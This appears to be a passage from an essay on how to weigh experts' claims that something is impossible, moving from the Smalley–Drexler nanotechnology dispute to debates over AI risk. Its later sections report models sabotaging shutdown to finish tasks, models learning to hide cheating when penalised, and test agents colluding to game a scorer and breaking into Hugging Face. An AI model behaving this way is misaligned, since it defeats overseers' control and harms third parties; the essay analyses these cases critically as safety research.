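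Bueno finds it unsurprising that most chemists accept Smalley's assessment of Drexler, because they generally share Smalley's belief that a claim about what is possible should lead to results they can detect and control. If Bueno is right, the agreement of a hundred chemists is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be.

Bueno thinks Smalley and Drexler lacked common standards for judging each other's theories, concepts and methods. But both accepted that nobody could build an assembler without suitable instruments, such as scanning-probe microscopes. Bueno infers that anyone deciding whether assemblers are possible must be able, at least in principle, to produce detectable results. On this basis he calls Smalley's overall approach "more adequate", though he adds that this does not vindicate Smalley's criticism of Drexler.

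Even that limited verdict is doubtful. Builders may need an instrument to make a device without needing it to judge whether the device is possible. Bueno gives the example of a machine meant to accelerate objects beyond the speed of light, which physicists can reject from theory alone. If theory can rule out one machine before any experiment, it may also be able to show that another is possible. The problem with Drexler's theory was that it covered too few of the particular reactions.

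Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, ask how the argument came to have only two sides. They call publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News* "para-scientific" media because they depend on close ties with formal scientific publishing but also seek other expert audiences. Journalists and editors recruited Drexler and Smalley and, in their view, helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into "two polarized views".

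The feature fits this account, because the magazine called it a "Point-Counterpoint" and asked whether assemblers were "physically possible", which invites a yes-or-no answer. William Schulz, the editor who coordinated it, had also written the October 2000 article that Drexler cited in his open letter as the source of a Smalley quotation. But the journalists did not have to create the disagreement, because Smalley had already called nanobots impossible in a government report and Drexler had publicly challenged him to defend his position.

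The two-sided format left out people such as Richard Jones. In a 2004 blog entry on the page *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile phone*, Jones wrote that Smalley commanded attention because of his Nobel Prize but had not delivered the "killer blow" that sceptics wanted. He argued that Smalley's reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would make conventional chemistry impossible too. He also described an experiment in which a microscope tip had joined parts of two iodobenzene molecules, which he suspected Smalley's argument would have ruled out. Because Jones was sceptical of Drexler's programme, his criticism of Smalley deserves more weight than the same criticism from one of Drexler's supporters.

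David Berube, in *Nano-Hype* (2006), described the exchange as "two people talking over each other". Steven Edwards, in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006), considered it an entertaining diversion for most nanotechnologists. He complained that *Nanosystems* gives the number of atoms in a manipulator arm but does not say which atoms they are or how anyone would put them together. This is also a problem for Smalley, because nobody can show in detail why a machine would fail if it has no detailed design. Edwards quotes James Von Ehr, whose company Zyvex hoped to build assemblers, as saying that Drexler had not helped himself by fighting with a Nobel winner. That judgement concerned status and would have been just as true if Drexler had been right about everything.

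In his *Wired* column "Stamping Out Good Science" (July 2004), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig accused the scientific establishment of wanting dangerous nanotechnology dismissed as summer-film fiction so that well-funded research could continue. Foresight Institute's *Lawrence Lessig on efforts to stamp out MNT research* quotes him as saying that "Science thus becomes irrational because we can't imagine government as rational." He meant that scientists expect politicians to overreact to a frightening possibility, so they deny it instead of asking for a sensible response. This is a plausible description of the pressure on Smalley. But Lessig was an adviser to Foresight, and a person's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false.

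Luke Muehlhauser divided the responsibility more evenly in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields grew slowly. Advocates of both had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists whose help they needed. Established researchers resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought them a lot of money. Cryobiologists and chemists then drew the limits of their fields to keep the advocates out, which sociologists call boundary work.

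Muehlhauser stressed that these were rough impressions, and that the doubtful feasibility of both technologies might fully explain their slow growth. His account also fits Drexler imperfectly, because Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, five years before his popular book. The specific acts of exclusion that Muehlhauser lists, such as blocking people from professional societies, all come from cryonics. Smalley's appeal to "the chemical community" and the removal of the feasibility study are better evidence of boundary work in nanotechnology.

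Many working scientists deplored the publicity Drexler received, but Bensaude-Vincent argued that the controversy helped expose assumptions that researchers would otherwise have left unstated.

### Clarke's law and the famous mistakes

Drexler ended his open letter by quoting Smalley's own remark about his colleagues that "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong". This was a neat debating point because it showed that Smalley had broken his own rule, but it was not evidence for assemblers. Anyone who accepts the rule because Smalley was eminent has the same reason to accept what he said about nanobots.

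Smalley also held, as part of the same rule, that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take. That part has held up well against Drexler's side. In 2003 Kurzweil predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease, but in late 2026 there is still no general-purpose assembler.

Smalley's maxim resembles the better-known first law of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and that one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Isaac Asimov later added the corollary that such scientists are probably right after all when the lay public rallies with great fervour and emotion around an idea they denounce.

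Drexler's admirers could cite Clarke's maxim, and Smalley's admirers could cite Asimov's, because much of the enthusiasm for assemblers came from outside chemistry. Both maxims contain some sense, since experts may fail to imagine a method unlike those they know, and the public may embrace an idea because it is exciting. But neither writer counted cases, and people can use one maxim or the other to justify almost any conclusion.

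The usual example in Clarke's favour is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time and, like Smalley, a winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method physicists then used, which was to fire particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments consumed far more energy than they released.

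The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the difficulty. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody yet knew of an element that behaved like this. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake was to extend a correct judgment about the process he knew to every other process. Smalley made a similar mistake when he concluded that no mechanical assembler was possible because using many fingers would be difficult.

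Cold fusion turned out differently. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device. They passed an electric current through heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) with a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Many physicists dismissed the claim within weeks, because ordinary fusion that made so much heat should also have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. Most other laboratories that tried the experiment found nothing. A US Department of Energy panel concluded later that year that the evidence was not persuasive, and a Google-funded effort reported in 2019 that it had found no cold fusion.

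Supporters of cold fusion replied that an unknown process might produce heat without the neutrons. Someone could have refuted Rutherford in 1933 with the same kind of argument, by appealing to a reaction he had not considered. That reaction existed, whereas the one proposed for cold fusion in 1989 apparently did not, but nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the form of the argument. The best evidence against cold fusion came from experiments that other people could repeat, and Smalley did no comparable experiment on assemblers.

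Some dismissals are never clearly proved right or wrong. Toumey quotes two researchers, Marvin Freiser and Paul Marcus, who in 1969 rejected Feynman's suggestion of storing information in individual atoms as speculation "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned". In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a scanning tunnelling microscope to write "IBM" in xenon atoms, and researchers have since stored a single bit in a single atom. The dismissal was wrong about the physics, but it has so far been right about practical machines, since no computer on sale stores information this way.

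Lists of famous mistakes are poor evidence of how often experts are wrong. A writer usually compiles such a list by starting with technologies that now exist and looking for someone who rejected them, so every dismissal found is an error. Finding the error rate would also require the correct dismissals, most of which are forgotten. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and nobody remembers the designs it then ignored. A list of famous correct dismissals would be unrepresentative too. Cold fusion is remembered only because the claim was so sensational.

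One working machine can disprove a claim of impossibility in an afternoon. A correct claim usually just remains unrefuted, and even after decades many people will hesitate to count it as a success, because someone might still find a way.

### What one expert's "impossible" is worth

Probability theory gives a better way to weigh an expert's claim that something is impossible. The claim's weight depends on how much more likely the expert is to make it when it is true than when it is false. The following numbers are invented.

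Suppose a reader thinks at first that there is a 20 per cent chance that some device is feasible. An expert would call it impossible 90 per cent of the time if it were impossible, and 40 per cent of the time if it were feasible. Among 1,000 such devices, 200 would be feasible and 800 would not. The expert would dismiss 80 of the feasible ones and 720 of the others, or 800 in all. The chance that a dismissed device is feasible is therefore

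80 / (80 + 720) = 10%.

The expert's testimony has halved the probability, which makes it useful evidence but far from proof. Nine in ten of this expert's dismissals are right, but the 80 that are wrong would be more than enough to fill a book of foolish predictions.

Now suppose the expert would say "impossible" 90 per cent of the time whether or not a device was feasible, perhaps because he dislikes the idea or wants to protect his funding. He would then dismiss 180 of the feasible devices along with the same 720 impossible ones. Of the 900 devices he dismissed, 20 per cent would be feasible, the same share as before he spoke. His statement could still be true, but it gives the reader no information. The same applies to an inventor who would call his invention feasible whether or not it was.

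| Chance of feasibility before the expert speaks | He says "impossible" if it is impossible | He says "impossible" if it is feasible | Chance of feasibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 16% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 64% |

The last row shows when Clarke's law could be right. If an idea already had an 80 per cent chance of success, even a fairly good expert who called it impossible would probably be wrong. But if the chance were 20 per cent, the law would hold only if the expert said "impossible" more than four times as often about feasible devices as about impossible ones, which would make the expert's verdict strong evidence that a device was feasible.

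A second expert with the same record would lower the chance from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent if he reached his opinion independently, but the chance would stay close to 10 per cent if he merely trusted the first expert. Bueno's point about the shared standards of chemists matters for this reason. The research group at Georgia Tech had at least read the letters, but its members shared much of Smalley's training and had heard the same arguments.

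A low probability may still call for action. Lovy, in defending Drexler, wrote that Fermi had told Szilard a chain reaction was not possible. But Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" in 1939 and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said about ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. If Smalley had persuaded a reader to lower their estimate of the chance of assemblers from 20 to 10 per cent, that reader would still have had a good reason to want the feasibility study that Congress dropped.

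### Smalley's field and its neighbours

The reliability of an expert's claim that something is impossible depends partly on the subject. Smalley researched carbon molecules, so he had good grounds for judging how carbon atoms react and how often an experiment gives an unwanted product. He was less familiar with enzymes and made a plain error about them. The design of factories with conveyors and error correction was even further from his own work.

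An assembler draws on several subjects, so no single specialist could judge all of it. Smalley's doubts about the number of workable reactions deserved more weight than his conclusion that nobody could ever build the machine. Drexler had thought about the design of molecular factories for longer than almost anyone, but that did not make him an authority on whether each reaction would work.

Researchers who moved atoms with scanning-probe microscopes worked more directly on the central question than Smalley or Drexler did. One of these researchers, Philip Moriarty, found fault with both sides. His mixed verdict is more informative than a simple "possible" or "impossible" because he distinguished between the parts of the problem that he had reason to know about.

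Experts can also be wrong within their own fields. Rutherford knew as much about atomic nuclei as anyone in 1933, but he could infer much less about undiscovered reactions than about known ones. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist, and measuring heat in an electrochemical cell was close to his speciality. He was wrong at least to conclude that the heat came from fusion, which was a question for nuclear physicists.

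An expert who publishes his reasons also changes how much his bare opinion should count. Before 2001, a layman who heard only that Smalley thought assemblers impossible could reasonably have assumed he had a strong argument. That was no longer a safe assumption once the argument was in print and other scientists had found the gap in it. His opinion still deserves some weight, because experienced chemists often sense that a scheme will fail before they can explain why. But Smalley had called his two problems "fundamental", and a reader who had seen both objections fail had good reason to raise his estimate some way back from 10 per cent towards 20.

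## The claim that machines will have no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun is about as eminent in machine learning as Smalley was in chemistry. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned about the risks of AI, while LeCun is not worried "at all" that it will wipe out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun has published his reasons.

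He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the most specific of those reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that the wish to dominate others comes from evolution, and that machines will lack it because they did not evolve.

### The argument from evolution

The article's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
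2. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems.
3. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce, so people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
5. An intelligent machine will therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and will not decide to take over.

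Zador and LeCun took their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, whereas the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They still expected armies to use AI as a weapon and many workers to lose their jobs to it, and they thought these dangers deserved more concern than an accidental takeover.

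The animals show that an intelligent creature need not want to dominate others, but the last step of the argument is weak. Natural selection gave animals their survival instinct, but something else might produce the same behaviour in a machine. People did not evolve a desire for banknotes, for example, yet nearly everyone wants money because it helps them get other things. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation. If this is correct, a machine with no survival instinct could still resist shutdown, and people could lose control of it even though it had no wish to rule them.

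The article also cites Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a fictional rule that forbids robots from harming people. A robot that never had a reason to harm anyone would not need such a rule, so Zador and LeCun were already relying partly on designers to add the right rules. LeCun soon made this his main argument.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the exchange. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by saying that LeCun had never addressed instrumental convergence directly. Olds wrote that a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money.

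Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then made the point mathematically. He described a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations and rewards with given probabilities. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had not put in any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

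Some invented numbers make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose the agent earns 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability of 0.01 that someone switches it off first. Disabling the switch costs the agent c, perhaps in time or effort. Its expected reward is then

- 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone, and
- 1 − c if it disables the switch.

The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever c is below 0.01. In Russell's version, pressing the button carries no penalty, so the agent presses it even if the risk of shutdown is one in a billion.

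Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and it is correct for the model. Its implications for real machines depend on how large c is, what else the agent can do and what its designers put in its objective. Most of the rest of the exchange was about those three things.

### LeCun's guardrails

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

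One of LeCun's replies was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true for short tasks with a clear end, such as delivering a single cup. But suppose the robot has to deliver one cup a day for 1,000 days, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone permanently switches it off before it delivers. It would expect to deliver about 99 cups. Disabling the switch would secure all 1,000, so it would be worth doing unless it meant giving up about 901 cups or more. Companies also want machines for tasks with no clear end, such as running a business or a laboratory indefinitely.

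He also wrote that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack. He argued that a second machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one "will win every time" if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He offered no evidence that they always do. Somebody would also have to build the second machine in time and give it a sound objective.

Zador doubted that attacking the human was the robot's best solution. He argued that a robot that was not omnipotent would risk retaliation, and that an omnipotent one could protect itself in countless other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around the switch. His point about retaliation is a good one because retaliation raises c. If attacking the human brought even a 2 per cent chance that other people would stop the robot before it delivered, c would be 0.02 and the robot should leave the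 switch alone. This is a reason to expect weak machines to behave, but a more capable machine could find ways to lower the risk. The force field does not help Zador's case because, as Russell replied, a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun's main answer was to change the objective. A designer can subtract a penalty P whenever the robot interferes with the switch, so that the robot gains from interfering only if c + P is below 0.01. With a penalty of 1, it never gains. LeCun compared a machine without such terms to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He argued that if a safeguard proved inadequate, people could add terms later, as societies do when they educate children and pass laws. He expected this to be much easier with machines, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

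The penalty works in the model, but machines with no reason to resist shutdown would not need one. LeCun had moved from the article's claim that the dangerous behaviour would not arise to the claim that competent designers would prevent it, much as Smalley moved from fingers to enzymes. The new claim may be true, but the argument about evolution does not support it.

### Russell's answer and the point they could not settle

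If designers penalize the robot for pressing the button, it might instead lock the kitchen door or lie to the human about what it is doing. Each new penalty removes one option, and the robot takes the best of those that remain. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there were too many caveats for designers to add each one to an objective, and that people had strong commercial reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who mostly sided with LeCun, agreed that matching a machine's values to human ones was "still a research challenge".

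Russell blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine optimises it. His best example came from LeCun, who had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. LeCun found this unremarkable. He said the company had corrected bad side effects after they emerged, just as engineers had improved early jetliners that lost their wings.

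The Facebook case counts against LeCun's claim that only fools choose bad objectives, but it supports his claim that people can correct them. Near the end, he wrote that he thought both sides accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives".

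The coffee example suggests how an objective could become impossible to change. A robot that maximises cups of coffee would expect to deliver fewer if someone changed its objective to tea, so it has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent shutdown. Facebook's engineers changed software that could not resist them, so their success is weak evidence that people could change the objective of a machine that could resist.

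Russell wanted designers to leave machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the owner can recognise the bad case and will switch the robot off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 on average, so the robot has a reason to protect the switch. This depends on the owner judging well and the robot remaining uncertain, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know how to guarantee both.

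Bengio, who tried to mediate, accepted that people have more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. But he worried that more powerful agents could exploit gaps in an objective more easily, do more damage and leave less time to respond. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed all eight billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would mean an expected loss of eight million lives.

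LeCun also wrote that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it had no way to deviate spontaneously. That was a fair description of most AI in 2019. He thought that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". By 2026, companies were running AI agents that worked on a task for days and chose their own steps, so researchers could observe some of the behaviour that LeCun and Russell had only been able to argue about.

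### From one robot to most goals

Russell's model has one goal and one button. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the exchange had identified the right question. He argued that they should have debated how likely it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the agent's goal, that seeking power is optimal or that training produces an agent that seeks it.

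Turner and four co-authors addressed the part about optimal behaviour in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an agent might have to choose between letting someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. If nothing is known about the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, so staying on is the best choice for three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the share rises to 99 per cent. The paper's theorems extend this to environments with suitable symmetries, where the best plan for most goals keeps options open. "Power" here means roughly the ability to achieve many different goals.

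But a company trains its system towards goals it has chosen, not goals picked at random, and one of them may be to accept shutdown. A trained agent may also behave quite differently from an ideal one that always finds the best plan. And an agent can keep its options open without taking power away from people, as a traveller does by buying a flexible ticket.

Philosophers have examined the limits of the mathematics. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to act. He found a bias towards preserving its own desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open. He did not find the other tendencies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the results support fears of catastrophe only weakly. David Thorstad reached a similarly sceptical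 conclusion in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024).

These criticisms weaken the case for expecting catastrophe, but they do not support the argument that machines will have no drive to dominate because they did not evolve. Gallow's agent did not evolve, yet it has some reason to stop people changing its desires. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems act on such reasons.

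### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a simple task and warned them that their computer might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at times sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. The rate of sabotage differed greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions told them to allow shutdown.

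Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test. The researchers read the reasoning it wrote out and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. When they told it explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

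This is good evidence against a survival instinct, which supports Zador and LeCun's claim that machines lack one. But Russell said that the robot would resist shutdown because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off, not because it had such an instinct. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is doing much the same thing. Google DeepMind's explanation therefore counts against the article's inference that a machine without the instinct will not behave as if it had one.

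Adding one sentence to clarify the instruction solved the problem, which supports LeCun's later argument about guardrails. Clearer wording was less successful in Palisade's tests. Palisade had tried increasingly firm versions of the instruction, which reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than in the user's message. That is awkward for LeCun's proposal, because a developer would normally put a guardrail in the system prompt.

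Language models may also acquire something like an instinct by a route that the 2019 article did not consider. In April, *Fortune* (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. One possible explanation is that they learned this from human writing, in which people often protect loved ones and even strangers. Models could in this way pick up behaviour that natural selection produced in humans, without having undergone natural selection themselves. The researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents. The behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and imitating human protectiveness is very different from wanting to dominate. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that intelligence and survival are as cleanly "decoupled" in AI as Zador and LeCun thought.

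### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Palisade's tests were artificial, and the models had little to gain or damage. A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

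Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The first to post had decided that it could not solve its task legitimately. The agents soon found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it and spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The investigators wrote in the full report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

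Nothing in this account suggests that the agents wanted to rule over people. Greenblatt wrote that they rarely seemed motivated even to deceive humans. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which is the opposite of a survival instinct. This behavior also shows that the coffee example is too simple, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others this way.

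On the main point, though, the incident fits Russell's argument better than the article's. The agents pursued a narrow objective, found that other people's computers were useful for it and broke into them. Zador and LeCun were probably right that these machines had no drive to dominate, but the agents did not need one to attack Hugging Face.

The evidence has limits. The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which may not fully show what caused their behaviour. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model that the investigators called "highly persistent", so other models might behave differently. The attack was also very far from a catastrophe.

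Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training language models and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, considers the incident a warning of something much worse. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures he gave in November. In Wiblin's summary, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. LeCun could fairly reply that he said machines would lack these traits. Christiano worries that training for high scores could eventually produce them, if removing human control became the best way to get a high score. No experiment has shown that happening outside a test.

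Christiano also reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Suppose cheating gains a model 1 point, developers catch it half the time and the penalty is 3 points. Cheating then loses the model half a point on average, so it does better to stop. But if it learns to hide its cheating well enough that developers catch it only one time in ten, it gains 0.7 points on average, so training rewards concealment. LeCun's guardrails would avoid this problem only if they responded to the cheating itself, whether or not anyone noticed it.

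### LeCun's position in late 2026

By August 2025, LeCun had made his proposal more specific. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wrote that designers should build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two most important would be empathy and submission to humans, alongside many simple ones. The Decoder gives his example of a robot that must not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He called these guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

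This is compatible with the 2019 article, since a machine that inherits no drives can still have the ones its designers choose. But it makes safety depend on the designers choosing well. LeCun was also describing a kind of system he wants people to build. Developers train today's language models to follow rules, but the models do not always follow them, as the shutdown tests showed.

He told Forlini in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

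LeCun may be right that better containment would have stopped the attack. But nobody asked the agents to break into another company. They did "exactly" what they were asked only in the sense that they were pursuing the score OpenAI had set, just as Russell's robot does exactly what its owner asked. LeCun's diagnosis also undermines his 2019 reply, in which he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. By his own account, OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had fitted very bad ones. His argument now depends on the people who build much more powerful systems being more careful than OpenAI was, and he has not explained why they will be.

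*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reported that Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that AI taking over the world was science fiction. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many different areas, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. Gradual progress would give people time to learn from failures, which is how jets became safe. But engineers could learn from early crashes because each one destroyed a single aircraft and left everyone else free to change the design. The comparison assumes that AI failures will also stay small enough to learn from, which Bengio had questioned in 2019.

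LeCun's other recent arguments concern machines' abilities rather than their motives. He said in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. At Sciences Po in Paris in September, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). When Elon Musk declared in November that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

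## The claims that dangerous AI is too distant and that experts are not worried

Some researchers have dismissed AI catastrophe because they think machines capable enough to be a threat are a long way off. Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison. He had taught AI at Stanford and co-founded the research group Google Brain, and by 2015 he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might face either problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

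Ng gave this interview to the news site Fusion by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) shared it under the same title. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. He also wrote it in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

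### From Mars to aeroplanes

Ng's evidence came from machine translation. The systems of the time had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". This was a fair criticism of the methods of 2015, but it was no guide to how long researchers would take to find better ones. An inefficient method can also succeed with enough data and computing power. Machine translation has since become good enough for everyday use, although the systems still learn from far more text than any person reads.

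The comparison also assumes that the danger would build up slowly. Settlers on Mars would see overpopulation coming for decades. But they would need breathable air on the day they landed, so somebody would have to solve that problem before launch. Ng did not explain why losing control of AI would be more like overpopulation than like a lack of air.

Ng has since given a different reason for the same conclusion. In a debate with Yoshua Bengio at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he argued that "our ability to control AI is improving" every year. Bengio called several of his claims "deadly wrong", according to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* (2025), and cited experiments in which models had faked agreement with users to avoid shutdown. Ng replied that models learn deception from human data, and that people can control and stop it once it appears.

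In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). A month later, in New Delhi, he called the claim that AI could wipe out humanity "ridiculous". He said that engineers had made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that "We are now in the middle of that process with AI." NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) also quotes him as saying there is "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems".

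This is hard to reconcile with the Mars comparison. In 2015 Ng thought the problem was too remote for anyone to work on usefully, and now he thinks engineers are halfway through it. The newer view may be right, but like LeCun's comparison with jets, it depends on failures staying small enough to learn from.

### Language models as a dead end

LeCun makes a more specific argument that dangerous AI is distant. It concerns large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote in 2023 that a system which learned only from language would never come close to thinking as people do, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". LeCun repeated in September 2026 that such models were not a viable path, a position he had held for years.

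He gave his reasons at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* describes. One was that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much information as a child receives through vision in four years. He concluded that training only on text cannot produce human-level intelligence.

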